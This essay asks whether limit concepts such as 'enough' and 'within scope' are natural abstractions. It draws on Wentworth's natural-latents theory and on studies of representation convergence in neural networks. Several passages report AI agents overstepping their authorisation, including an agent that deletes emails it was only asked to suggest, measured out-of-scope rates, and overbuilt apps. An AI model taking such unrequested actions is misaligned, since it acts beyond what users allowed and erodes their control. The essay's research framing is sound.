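# Whether "enough" and reasonable scope are natural abstractions that learners converge on

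## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that very different learners, human or artificial, will end up using many of the same concepts, because some ways of summarising the world are far more useful for prediction than others. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gave the conjecture its standard form in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), and discussions of it usually use physical examples such as trees, dogs and the temperature of a gas. But people also rely on concepts that limit what they do, such as when they have done enough, whether their efforts are in proportion, when a job is over and what falls within a request. It is much less clear whether these concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense.

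Suppose a garden's owner goes away for a few days and asks a helper to water it. How much water is enough depends on the plants. Ten litres may suit a bed of lettuces but drown a tray of cacti. Whether the job is finished depends on the request, which could mean one watering this evening or one every evening until the owner returns. If the tap fails, how much trouble is proportionate depends on what the garden is worth. Hiring a water tanker makes sense for a nursery full of stock but not for a window box. Whether the helper may borrow the neighbour's hose depends on social rules, which someone could get wrong even if they knew everything about plants.

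AI safety writing has its own version of this errand, the tale of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, told Nautilus that the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* is a better picture of AI going wrong than the Terminator, because the broom does not rebel but fills the cauldron too well. The reference article *Low impact* suggests that the brooms may keep pouring to be as certain as possible that the cauldron is full. Arbital's *Mild optimization* describes the opposite behaviour, a system that paints one car pink when asked to, and then stops. The garden is a harder case than the flooded workshop, where everyone can see that something has gone wrong, because a sensible helper could be off by a few litres, or misjudge the neighbour, and not know it.

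### Learners and natural abstractions

A learner is any system that builds a model of its surroundings from experience, such as a person, an animal or a neural network. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, an essay on Wentworth's theory, offers an everyday test for having a concept: anyone who can pick a dog out of a lineup of mammals has the concept of a dog. A good concept also lets a learner correctly predict things about dogs it has never met.

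Having such a concept means ignoring most of what there is to know about each dog. *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, illustrates this with a computer. Someone who tracks only the voltages at various points in its chips can usually predict what it will do almost as well as someone who tracks the vast number of electrons moving through them. Someone who ignores the exact voltages and thinks in terms of logic circuits still predicts well. The review also explains why different learners might ignore the same details. A mouse fleeing a cat has no use for the motion of each of the cat's hairs, because noise drowns out such small effects before they can reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse, and they would also matter to a creature with quite different aims.

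Temperature works the same way. Chaos soon wipes out nearly all information about the individual molecules of a gas, but their average energy persists, so a learner that wants to predict the gas later can use little else. (*Natural Latents* gives this as an example of a natural latent, a hidden variable that accounts for what separate observations have in common.) A natural abstraction is a summary of part of the world that a wide range of learners come to use because it is useful for prediction. Critics dispute whether natural abstractions exist, but not the definition. Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), for example, opens by stating the hypothesis in much these terms. The hypothesis doesn't require every learner to have every concept already. A person who has never seen snow lacks the concept but will acquire it from very few examples.

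### Four concepts that limit action

"Enough", "proportionate", "finished" and "within scope" are all limit concepts. An amount is enough when it serves a purpose and more would add nothing worth having. An effort is proportionate when the time and resources it takes, and its side effects, are in keeping with what is at stake. A task is finished when everything the request called for has been done. An action is within scope when the request permits it, even if it doesn't name it.

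These definitions all depend on something besides the act itself, whether a purpose, a stake or a request. Whether ten litres is enough depends on what it is for, while an oak is a tree whatever anyone wants from it. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* raised a similar worry about chairs. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats vary a great deal physically but are united by the fact that one person can sit on them, which is a different kind of unity from that of dogs or gases. Another reader observed that the meanings of words such as "pest" and "contamination" include a judgement of good or bad. "Excessive" looks like such a word, and if it is, its border is value-laden, meaning that nobody can apply it without knowing what someone cares about.

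An AI can also meet some of the four limits and not others. Voloshin (2026), in *Stop treating AI agents like mind readers*, describes asking an AI for a basic four-function calculator and getting an app with a login page and a leaderboard, which is a failure of enough. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a subtler case. Emily asks an AI agent, a language model that can operate software, to suggest which messages in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but along the way it archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. The deleted emails turn out to be promotions, and she loses nothing important. Although the agent finished the task and did no harm, Zhang and colleagues still treat its actions as a breach of scope, and their tests judge completion and scope separately.

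One can also do too little. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic wants its Claude models to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from. One who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want its content rewritten.

### Ordering, form and setting

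The question of whether "enough" is a natural abstraction combines several questions that may have different answers. A limit concept has an ordering, which ranks cases. For example, a flooded flower bed is more overwatered than a soggy one. It also has a form, which is a general rule such as "the least amount that serves the purpose", and a setting, which is where the line falls in a given case, such as at ten litres of water.

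Learners could converge on one of these and not on another. Two gardeners might follow the same rule and rank every outcome alike, but stop at different points because only one of them minds a few yellow leaves. Learners might also rank outcomes differently. For example, whether they think it is more excessive to wake a neighbour at midnight to ask for the hose or to take it without asking depends on how they weigh sleep against property.

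In one case from American law, the setting changed. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* recalls that the law once gave landowners control of everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane arrived, the law changed so that owners could not forbid flights overhead. The commenter thinks the concept of owning land had always served a loosely defined purpose, and people changed it when it began to get in the way of something else they valued. The ordering plausibly stayed the same, since a low flight intrudes more than a high one under either rule.

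There is a theoretical reason to expect settings to be the weak point. One of the sub-claims into which Erik and colleagues divide the hypothesis is that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. Their example is a rotating gear. A learner could track its speed, its temperature, or any of endlessly many weighted mixtures of the two, each slightly different from the next. The claim is that real learners use speed and temperature rather than the mixtures. Wentworth relied heavily on this point when replying to comments on the 2021 post. He argued that if no natural abstraction lies arbitrarily close to another, one person can work out what another means by a word without a massive number of examples.

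Amounts of water have no such gaps between them. A setting of ten litres is close to a setting of ten and a half, and neither stands out as a number. A particular amount might stand out because of the plants, if their roots rot above a sharp threshold.

So we shouldn't expect a single yes or no. *What is the natural abstractions hypothesis?*, an introductory explainer, raises the possibility that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions but the values themselves are not. In the garden, the point at which a lettuce wilts could be a natural abstraction even if the owner's tolerance for wilted lettuce is not.

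### Two views of where limits come from

Some people expect limit concepts such as "enough" and "finished" to be as learnable as physical ones. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) says the theory should cover cars, trees, rolling, orange-ness and most of what people have words for, and "enough" and "finished" are very common words. Wentworth's general argument also seems to apply to them. He argues that natural abstractions carry information relevant to many things in many places, and so to whatever a particular agent happens to care about. Almost any agent with limited time or water benefits from knowing when more effort stops being worthwhile.

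Even a custom can become natural in this sense. A commenter suggested, and Wentworth agreed, that when influential agents use an otherwise unnatural abstraction, everyone else then needs it to predict what happens. A street's rule about borrowing hoses would qualify on a small scale, because anyone trying to predict quarrels on that street would need to know the rule.

Others think that limits are set by social agreement and that the facts don't determine them. The same commenter argued that learners can recover a human concept only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, rather than on people's evolutionary or cultural history. This seemed more plausible for "trees" than for "justice". Another pointed out that languages, cultures and even academic fields arrive at different abstractions although human brains are nearly identical. A third described traditional Polynesian navigators,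 who steer by imagining a reference island and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the island was an emergency refuge, though the navigators sometimes made it up. The two groups had great difficulty understanding each other, even though both were thinking about how to cross the same sea.

I would not want to overstate the distance between these camps.

Both accept that a learner can pick up human limits, but they differ over where it has to look. Any careful observer of British traffic learns that people drive on the left, but nobody could deduce this from cars and roads alone. Driving on the left is a convention, a setting that people share because others do and that could have been different. If the settings of "enough" and "within scope" are mostly conventions, a learner can reach the human version only by studying humans, and a learner that studies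 different humans will reach a different version.

### Evidence that would decide the matter

Agreement between learners is weak evidence for a natural abstraction if they copied one another. This is a serious obstacle with language models, which learn from human writing. Askell and colleagues expect Claude to reason in human concepts by default for that reason, so when Claude and an editor agree about how far to revise an essay, their judgments are not independent. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, provides better evidence, and Erik and colleagues cite the human chess concepts inside it in support of the hypothesis. Similar evidence for limit concepts would come from learners that draw the line where people do without access to human verdicts on what is excessive.

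Agreement among people raises the same difficulty. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) discusses the legal test that compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would do. The test seems fuzzy, but few disputes lead to a lawsuit and fewer reach court, which the paper takes as a sign that people mostly share an understanding of reasonable behaviour. That may be true, but lawsuits are also expensive, and people under one legal system have had plenty of chances to learn its expectations from each other.

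Agreement that holds in new cases would be a stronger sign. Wentworth notes that when people first saw cells in wood under a microscope, they did not conclude that trees were something else. The aeroplane, however, did overturn the idea that landowners own the sky above their land. Two learners who have agreed on every familiar garden should therefore be tested on an unfamiliar one, without being told the answer beforehand.

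In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how much that last condition matters. They ran Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out the permitted scope. The agent took overeager actions, meaning ones that went beyond what the request allowed, in 17.1% of runs without the statement of scope and 0.0% of runs with it. Some of the gap may come from the statement reminding the agent to be careful, but a test that includes it mostly measures whether the agent can read the scope from the prompt.

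The third thing to look for is agreement that grows as models improve. If good prediction leads to the human version of "enough", better predictors should come closer to it. If agreement peaks and then falls, learners converge on the human version only when their ability is roughly human. If better models agree more closely on orderings but their settings still match whichever community they learned from, that would favour the view that people set these lines by convention.

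### Why the answer matters for AI

People who instruct AI agents seldom list what is off limits, as Qu and colleagues observe, so the agent has to infer the limits from context. Agents often misjudge or disregard those limits. Zhang and colleagues recorded 6,864 runs across 24 combinations of model, software and reasoning effort, and the agents left their authorised scope in 19.2% of the runs.

The hope is that this will improve as AI comes to understand the world better. Beren Millidge argues in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) that a model learns human values as part of its general picture of the world, because people discuss them constantly and so provide ample data. It therefore seems less and less likely that an AI will fail to understand those values as it becomes more capable. By the same reasoning, a more capable helper would understand the modest limits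 implied by "just water the garden" better than a weak one. Anthropic's approach depends on something close to this, since Askell and colleagues generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules, partly because rules fail to anticipate every situation.

Zhang and colleagues found no such improvement from extra reasoning. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. This is weak evidence against the hope, because thinking for longer is not the same as having a better model of the world. The tests also record only what agents did, and an agent can have a concept without being motivated by it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the company Goodfire AI, attributes the main difficulty to what AIs come to want rather than to confusion about what people want.

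How much a better world model can help depends on which parts of these concepts are natural. If all three are, a sufficiently good learner could tend the garden unsupervised. If only the ordering and the form are, someone will still have to tell it about the hose, though it will know that flooding the lettuces is worse than soaking them and that it should use no more water than they need.

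## What makes a concept natural, and can "enough" qualify?

Wentworth's hypothesis combines several claims, and "enough" could satisfy some and fail others. Erik and colleagues separate them in their review. The first, which few people dispute, is that small, accurate summaries of large systems exist. The second is that most learners use subsets of a common pool of abstractions. One learner may track a gear's speed and another its mass, but neither tracks the thermal motion of a single atom inside it. The pool is also supposed to be roughly discrete, with gaps between its members, and general-purpose learners can supposedly acquire anything in it that isn't too complex for them. Finally, the everyday concepts of humans and the concepts of neural networks are supposed to belong to the pool, though it may also contain many abstractions that no human has ever needed.

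In the discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural*, Wentworth says that learners must share an environment but need not share senses or goals. Humans can't see radio waves or infrared, for example, yet both became useful concepts once people were capable enough to detect them. He says that if capable learners with different goals failed to converge, that would be one of the clearest refutations of the hypothesis, provided the goals called for general-purpose ability.

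That is a demanding standard for a concept like "enough", which depends on a purpose. The claim about overlap still looks fairly safe, since almost any learner with limited supplies has a use for the concept, but the claim about discreteness seems harder to defend.

### A line that can slide

Wentworth's case for discreteness rests on how quickly people learn words. Even babies need only a handful of examples, and *Natural Latents*, a 2025 paper by Wentworth and David Lorell, infers that babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word. Wentworth argues that fine distinctions are compatible with this claim, so someone may recognise seventeen kinds of snow as long as each is unambiguous. Erik and colleagues allow concepts to have slightly fuzzy boundaries, since slightly different versions of a concept may suit learners with different values or surroundings,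 but not so fuzzy that one concept overlaps with the next.

In *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*, Nate Soares illustrates a gap between concepts with a box of gas. Suppose someone has to predict the velocity of particle 57 a long time from now. Short of simulating the whole box, the best possible forecast is a statistical one based on the average energy of the particles. A slightly cleverer forecaster would not discover some "double-energy" that predicts the velocity slightly better.

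A cut-off in litres has no such empty space around it, so a learner who places it slightly wrong will predict a gardener's behaviour nearly as well as one who places it exactly.

The ordering along the scale is a good candidate for a natural abstraction, though where the line falls on it is a poor one. A commenter on *Abstractions are not Natural* points out that distance is a natural abstraction but the metre is not, since other cultures have measured in yards, cubits and stadia. If cultural history ran again, people would probably end up with different units but would still think trees taller than grass. The same commenter discusses honeybees, which switch from one kind of dance to another when food lies beyond a certain distance. That threshold may well be peculiar to bees.

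Goals can fix a boundary where the scale itself doesn't. Alfred Harwood's essay illustrates this with a toy game on a grid of 36 pixels, each black or white. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores points for a white rim and a black square in the middle. If both must keep their programs short, Harwood expects the first to develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second to develop "rim" and "middle", even though both observe the same grid in the same way.

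One reply to Harwood is to put both systems on the same board. Each then has to predict the other's moves, so it needs the other's concepts as well as its own, just as anyone predicting quarrels on a street needs to know the street's rule about hoses. Wentworth and Lorell's mathematics can partly explain what it takes for two learners to end up with the same border.

### When one learner's concept must be recoverable from another's

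*Natural Latents* starts with two learners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, such as the watering records of two towns. Both assign the same probability to every combination of entries, but they may explain the records with quite different hidden variables, called latents. Alice's latent is L and Bob's is M. The question is when Alice, knowing nothing about M, can be certain that someone could work out L from it.

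Two conditions settle the answer. The first is mediation, and it requires a latent to account for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. Once L is known, learning X₁ should give no further help in predicting X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

For example, repeated rolls of a loaded die are related only through the loading. A run of sixes gives someone more reason to expect another six only if they don't already know how the die is loaded.

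The other condition is redundancy, which requires that anyone can read the latent off either observation alone. In the strict case L is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Real cases are only approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell ask that little doubt should remain:

H(L | Xᵢ) ≤ ε, for each i

Here H(L | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about L, in bits, that remains after seeing Xᵢ. An unseen toss of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty, and a known fact has none. The paper's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, and almost any small patch of the frame reveals that colour.

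A natural latent is one that satisfies both conditions. The central theorem is that if one latent mediates between the observations and another is redundant across them, the mediating latent determines the redundant one. To prove the exact case, let M mediate between X₁ and X₂, and let R be a variable that one can compute from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given M, the two observations are independent, so the copy of R computed from X₁ is independent of the copy computed from X₂. But the two copies are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary, so R is fixed once M is known.

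When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R given M is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med measures how far M falls short of mediating and ε_red measures how far R falls short of being redundant. If both errors are small, M still nearly determines R.

Alice's guarantee follows because a natural latent L is redundant, and any latent M that Bob uses mediates by assumption, so M determines L. If M is also natural, L and M determine each other and are the same concept under different labels.

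Wentworth and Lorell also prove that natural latents are the only ones guaranteed to translate, at least among learners who agree on the observations and whose latents explain how those observations are related. Bob may use any latent that mediates, and X₁ itself mediates trivially, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by being told X₁. His latent might therefore be a memorised copy of the first town's records, and Alice's concept is recoverable from that only if it is a function of X₁. Bob might instead have memorised X₂, so her concept must also be a function of X₂. Together, these two requirements make up the redundancy condition.

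Temperature, the standard example, meets both conditions. When a gas in a closed container is at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks of it have nearly the same temperature, so temperature is redundant. Temperature also mediates between the chunks, because chaos wipes out any other connection between them. Any learner that can explain how the chunks are related must therefore represent temperature somewhere in its model.

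Many pairs of observations have no natural latent at all. An exact one exists only when some quantity can be calculated from either observation, always with the same result, and accounts for everything else the two observations share.

### Three ways for gardeners to share a limit

Suppose two towns share a convention for how much water a standard bed should get, either 10 or 20 litres with equal prior probability. Each town's records give the right figure 99% of the time, with independent errors. The convention mediates perfectly, because the records are related only through it. It is also nearly redundant, because reading one town's records reduces uncertainty about the convention from 1 bit to about 0.08 bits. If each town kept three independent entries instead of one, the remaining uncertainty would fall to about 0.002 bits.

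By the theorem, any other latent that explains why the towns agree must leave at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the convention. For example, Bob might never have thought about conventions but know that both towns got their gardening advice from the same leaflet. If the leaflet explains why the records match, it must also show whether the figure is 10 or 20.

The towns could have settled on either figure, because nothing about the plants or soil determined the choice. The one they chose is still a natural latent over their records. The limit is therefore conventional, but it is also natural in Wentworth and Lorell's sense, because anyone who can explain the observations can recover it.

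If every gardener instead has a private limit unrelated to anyone else's, and we ignore shared influences such as the weather, the records of any two gardeners are independent. A constant latent then mediates between them, because there is no correlation to explain. By the theorem, any proposed "common limit" that can be determined from either gardener's records alone, with at most 0.08 bits of uncertainty, can carry at most 0.16 bits of information in total. The only exact natural latent is a constant, so there is no shared limit for learners to find.

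This depends on the limits being completely unrelated. If gardeners' limits vary around some unknown average, the records of five hundred gardeners will give roughly the same average as the records of another five hundred, so the two groups share an average even though no individual's limit is shared. A learner could know how much water gardeners tend to think is enough and still have little idea when a particular gardener will stop.

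The remaining case is the most realistic. The towns share a convention, but it can be any amount on a fine scale, and the records scatter around it. *Natural Latents* gives an example with the same structure, in which Carol has a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it a thousand times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another thousand flips. The exact bias mediates perfectly between the batches, but a thousand flips determine it only to within about 0.03 either way. The majority verdict doesn't fully mediate between the batches, but it is easier to determine from just one of them. Unless the coin is almost fair, both batches give the same verdict, and seeing one batch leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's verdict.

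The verdict doesn't fully mediate, though. If all Carol knows is that heads won, then 900 heads in the first batch should still make her expect about 900 in the second. On the same assumptions, the two batches carry about 3.9 bits of information about each other, and the majority verdict accounts for only about 0.9 of them. Carol could sort the share of heads into finer bands instead, and the approximate results are these:

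| Equal bands for the share of heads | Doubt about one batch's band after seeing the other batch (bits) | Connection between the batches left unexplained (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (majority verdict) | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Finer bands explain more but are harder to determine from the flips, and no number of bands does both well. A reply under *$500 Bounty Problem*, a post about a related conjecture, describes the same trade-off in general terms, with redundancy improving and mediation getting worse as the finer digits of a latent are dropped. More flips wouldn't remove the trade-off, because they would make any given set of bands easier to determine but also reveal finer detail that those bands leave out.

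A looser definition helps only a little. Wentworth and Lorell used to work with a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that the second observation add nothing about the latent once the first is known. The exact bias comes closer to meeting this, but the second thousand flips still add about half a bit. The weaker definition is also unlikely to reveal a class of natural latents that the stricter one misses. In August 2025 the two announced a proof that whenever a latent of the weaker kind approximately exists, so does one of the stricter kind. The Alignment Forum version of *Natural Latents* carries a note that the proof had a fatal flaw, but *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* has since supplied a new one.

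So the theorem gives no guarantee for a convention on a fine scale. This is a limited problem in practice. Temperature is also continuous, and nobody can read it to the last decimal place from any chunk of gas, but people manage well with the decimals they have. Uncertainty measured in bits counts the hundredth decimal as heavily as the first, while a gardener only cares about uncertainty in litres. Two learners who had studied long runs of the towns' records might put the convention at 14.0 and 14.2 litres, a difference too small to harm the lettuces.

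The sliding line is therefore a serious problem only when the records are few or very scattered. With plenty of records of a real convention, learners will agree closely enough for watering. If there is no convention, as with the private limits, no amount of data from other gardeners will produce one.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem's biggest assumption is that Alice and Bob already assign the same probabilities to the observations. A botanist who knew everything about lettuces but had never seen the towns' records would assign different probabilities to them, so the theorem would not apply. It therefore can't show that a learner with an excellent model of plants, water and soil will arrive at 10 litres. It does show that a learner who predicts the towns as well as their residents do, and can explain why the towns match, has the convention somewhere in its model.

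The proof shows only that Bob has the convention somewhere in what he knows, which may just mean that someone could calculate it from the rest of his knowledge. Erik and colleagues illustrate this problem with one-way functions from cryptography, which are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The output contains all the information in the input, but nobody can practically recover the input from it. Wentworth fully accepted this criticism and said he was working on it. A limit that an AI system can't access does little to help it stop watering at the right time.

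*Natural Latents* gives a reason to expect learners to represent natural latents fairly directly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a learner that can store or pass on only a little information should tend to use it as an intermediate step. It is also the largest variable that is redundant, so a learner that can't rely on any single input should tend to keep track of it. Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as intuition. It is plausible, but they prove only that translation is possible.

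Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and different divisions can give different answers. When X₁ was one gardener's records and X₂ was another's, there was no shared limit. But if X₁ and X₂ are the same gardener's records for May and June, a steady private limit is close to a natural latent, because either month reveals roughly where the limit lies and the limit explains why the months are alike. So whether "enough" is natural depends partly on whose behaviour we consider.

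Erik and colleagues raise a more troubling version of this objection. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions contain redundant information, since either one reveals the side. But physicists could just as reasonably describe the pair by its centre of mass and the separation between the particles, which removes the redundancy. Recording the towns' average figure in one column and the difference between their figures in the other would do the same.

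Wentworth replies that the universe has a strongly preferred way of being divided up, because causes act locally and learners receive their data from particular places at particular times. One of the reviewers was tentatively unconvinced, since the centre of mass seems a reasonable thing for a physicist to use. Wentworth's argument is stronger in the garden example. Evidence about watering comes from particular towns, people and days, and it's hard to picture a learner that encountered the averages and differences first.

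### Objections to the theory as a whole

Some of the strongest criticism concerns how much Wentworth's earlier mathematics established. His telephone theorem describes what happens to information as it passes down a long chain of variables. Wentworth cited it as grounds for thinking that distant parts of a system interact only through a fairly low-dimensional summary, one that takes few numbers to write down. Erik and colleagues pointed out that the theorem places no limit on the size of the summary, and that it holds even when the chain passes on all its information. Wentworth conceded the point, saying he had been "a bit overexcited" and had relied on intuitions from physics that are arguably not true in general.

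The newer theorems don't restrict how large a natural latent can be either, which matters for concepts like "enough" that set a limit. A town's convention might be a single figure, or it might be a forty-page by-law with a separate figure for every plant, soil and month. If both towns followed the by-law and their records were full enough, the by-law would be a natural latent too, but nobody could learn it from a few examples. Wentworth's partial answer, which he gave about the DNA that trees have in common, is that people can refer to a summary too large to hold in their heads, and even reason about it, without writing it out. A helper could likewise have the concept of "what the by-law allows" and look up the figure when needed.

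Soares writes in his review that he pressed Wentworth on an earlier theorem and found that it worked only with infinitely many variables, so it did not apply to windows, since there are only finitely many of them. He thought the intuitions were good but the technical results were oversold. Wentworth replied in the comments that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty of extending the results to finite approximations."

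*Natural Latents* largely answers this objection, since it needs only two observations and tracks errors explicitly. But it doesn't answer a related point from Erik and colleagues, that most useful abstractions matter at moderate distances and then fade. A gear's speed matters to someone standing next to it but not to someone in another galaxy. Similarly, neighbours' understanding about borrowing hoses is a natural abstraction for anyone predicting their street but negligible for anyone predicting the country. An AI system trained on the whole world's writing could reasonably treat it as noise.

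Erik and colleagues were also concerned that no major experiments had appeared almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. Wentworth had run some smaller ones. An attempt to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple simulated world of cells on a grid, basically failed, while one on an image-generating network went well. *Natural Latents* cites evidence for convergence that comes largely from other groups, some of which compared the internals of neural networks.

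Soares suspects that once the theory is loose enough to include windows, it will admit a great many natural abstractions, and that a mind's design, training and objectives will determine which of them it attends to. Charlie Steiner's *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* raises a similar worry about human values. People have several overlapping concepts of human values, which they use in different contexts. Steiner argues that if one of these is natural, it is just as plausible that nearly all of them are, and that they may even form a continuum. The world's structure would then rule out most other concepts, but someone would still have to choose examples carefully to distinguish the intended one from similar ones.

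The worry applies even more to limits than to values. "Enough water" can mean enough to keep the plants alive, enough for a good crop, enough to satisfy the owner, or as much as the neighbours would use. All four meanings could be natural, and a helper could learn them all and still act on the wrong one. Wentworth's usual defence, that natural abstractions are discrete, helps somewhat here, because the four meanings are distinct and a few examples might well separate them. It helps less within any one meaning, where the threshold can shift gradually.

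*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* tentatively argues that naturalness comes in degrees, so learners should settle on the most natural version of a concept, or on a minimal core shared by its versions. A commenter objected that this seems to grant Steiner's point, since learners would then acquire a different concept from the one people wanted them to have. The objection looks correct for limits. The core shared by many towns' ideas of "enough" would include the ordering and perhaps the form, but not what the towns disagree about, including the number of litres.

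## Do separately trained learners converge in practice?

The theorem about natural latents assumes that two learners make the same predictions, but real learners never quite do. We therefore need experiments to find out how far their concepts overlap. Most experiments so far have used pictures, captions, exam questions and common nouns, so they give only indirect evidence about whether learners converge on "enough".

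### Comparing networks by their neighbours

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats alike. The numbers in one network don't correspond to those in another, so researchers compare the relations between inputs instead. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the pictures to vision networks and the captions to language models trained only on text. For each picture they listed the ten others that the vision network placed closest. They did the same for the captions and counted how many items appeared on both lists. With n pictures and k neighbours for each, the score is

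agreement = (1/n) × Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists of neighbours for item i. Identical lists throughout would give a score of 1.

Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on many tasks resembled one another, while weak ones varied more. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They concluded that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and named the hypothesis after Plato's ideal forms. It closely resembles Wentworth's hypothesis, but concerns whole representations rather than single concepts.

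The highest score between a language model and a vision network was only 0.16, meaning the two lists of ten shared an average of 1.6 items, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement. Their mathematical argument also applies strictly only when each kind of observation carries all the information about the underlying event, which captions don't. They give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an idea that is easy to write but hard to photograph. "Finished" is also hard to photograph, since a picture of a wet flower bed doesn't show whether the owner asked for one watering or five.

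### How much similarity needs no learning

Some of the early evidence came from another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one network match those in another, so it depends on the sizes of the similarities and not just on which inputs are neighbours. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that CKA rises with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more accidental similarity. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances at a high score.

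Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that pictures no longer went with their own text, and recomputing the best score many times. They then took as a threshold the score that shuffled pairs exceed only about one time in twenty:

corrected score = (observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or 0 if this is negative

If shuffled pairs often reach a similarity score of 0.4, a raw score of 0.5 falls to 0.17 after correcting for chance. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA, which compares overall geometry, and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation between agreement about neighbours and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to which, but not on an overall geometry.

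The correction may have removed too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that some layers have higher chance scores than others, and that the threshold tends to follow the highest score even if the real match lies in another layer. In one family of language models, the correction turned a trend that rose with model size (0.68) into one that fell (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction. They regard convergence of the overall geometry as an open question, which seems right.

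Untrained networks can resemble one another more than chance would predict. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and to versions of them with random weights. The average CKA between networks was 0.864 for the untrained versions and 0.612 for the trained ones, though accidental similarity probably inflates these raw scores. The untrained networks also shared 59% of their nearest neighbours, compared with 44% for the trained ones and less than 1% expected by chance. Networks of similar design that receive the same text evidently group some of it in similar ways before training.

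The size of the gap is less certain, because elsewhere in the same paper trained models score between 0.83 and 0.90 on CKA, and the main text doesn't reconcile those figures with 0.612. The result is still a good reason to check any claim of convergence against untrained networks. It casts more doubt on comparisons between language models than on comparisons between pictures and captions, because pictures and captions share few surface features that an untrained network could pick up.

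Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They conjecture that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, whereas other subjects allow many ways to reach a good answer.

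### The same order at different distances

If networks agree about neighbours but not about overall geometry, they may agree only over short distances, or they may agree about which things are related but not about how closely. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations by comparing both neighbours and the shortest network of links that joins all the items. Both kinds of agreement tended to rise with model size. The paper then gave less credit for a shared link when the two models disagreed about its length. A link 10% longer in one model than in the other earns 0.91 of full credit under the mildest rule, 0.39 under the next, and almost nothing under the one after that.

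The average score for neighbours fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value under these three rules, and the advantage of larger models shrank too. By a rough calculation, all three figures are consistent with an average mismatch of about a sixth, with small mismatches more common than large ones. An error of that size would rarely matter when watering a garden, but it may matter more in a space with thousands of dimensions, because most items there lie at similar distances from one another.

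The evidence for agreement over long distances is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues showed that the shortest network joining all the items always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and that these links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The network comparison by You and colleagues therefore largely repeated their comparison of nearest neighbours. Their finding about distances doesn't depend on the network comparison.

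Shi and colleagues also proved that two learners can agree perfectly on order and still disagree on distance. In their idealised model, both learners discover which items tend to occur together, but they use different training objectives. With enough data, if the first puts two items at a squared distance D, the second puts them at

g(D) = 2 × (1 − e^(−D/2t))

where t is a setting of the training process. If t is one half, squared distances of 1 and 2 for the first learner become about 1.26 and 1.73 for the second. Both learners rank every pair of items identically. But suppose someone counts two items as similar when their squared distance is below 1.1. The closer pair then passes for the first learner and fails for the second.

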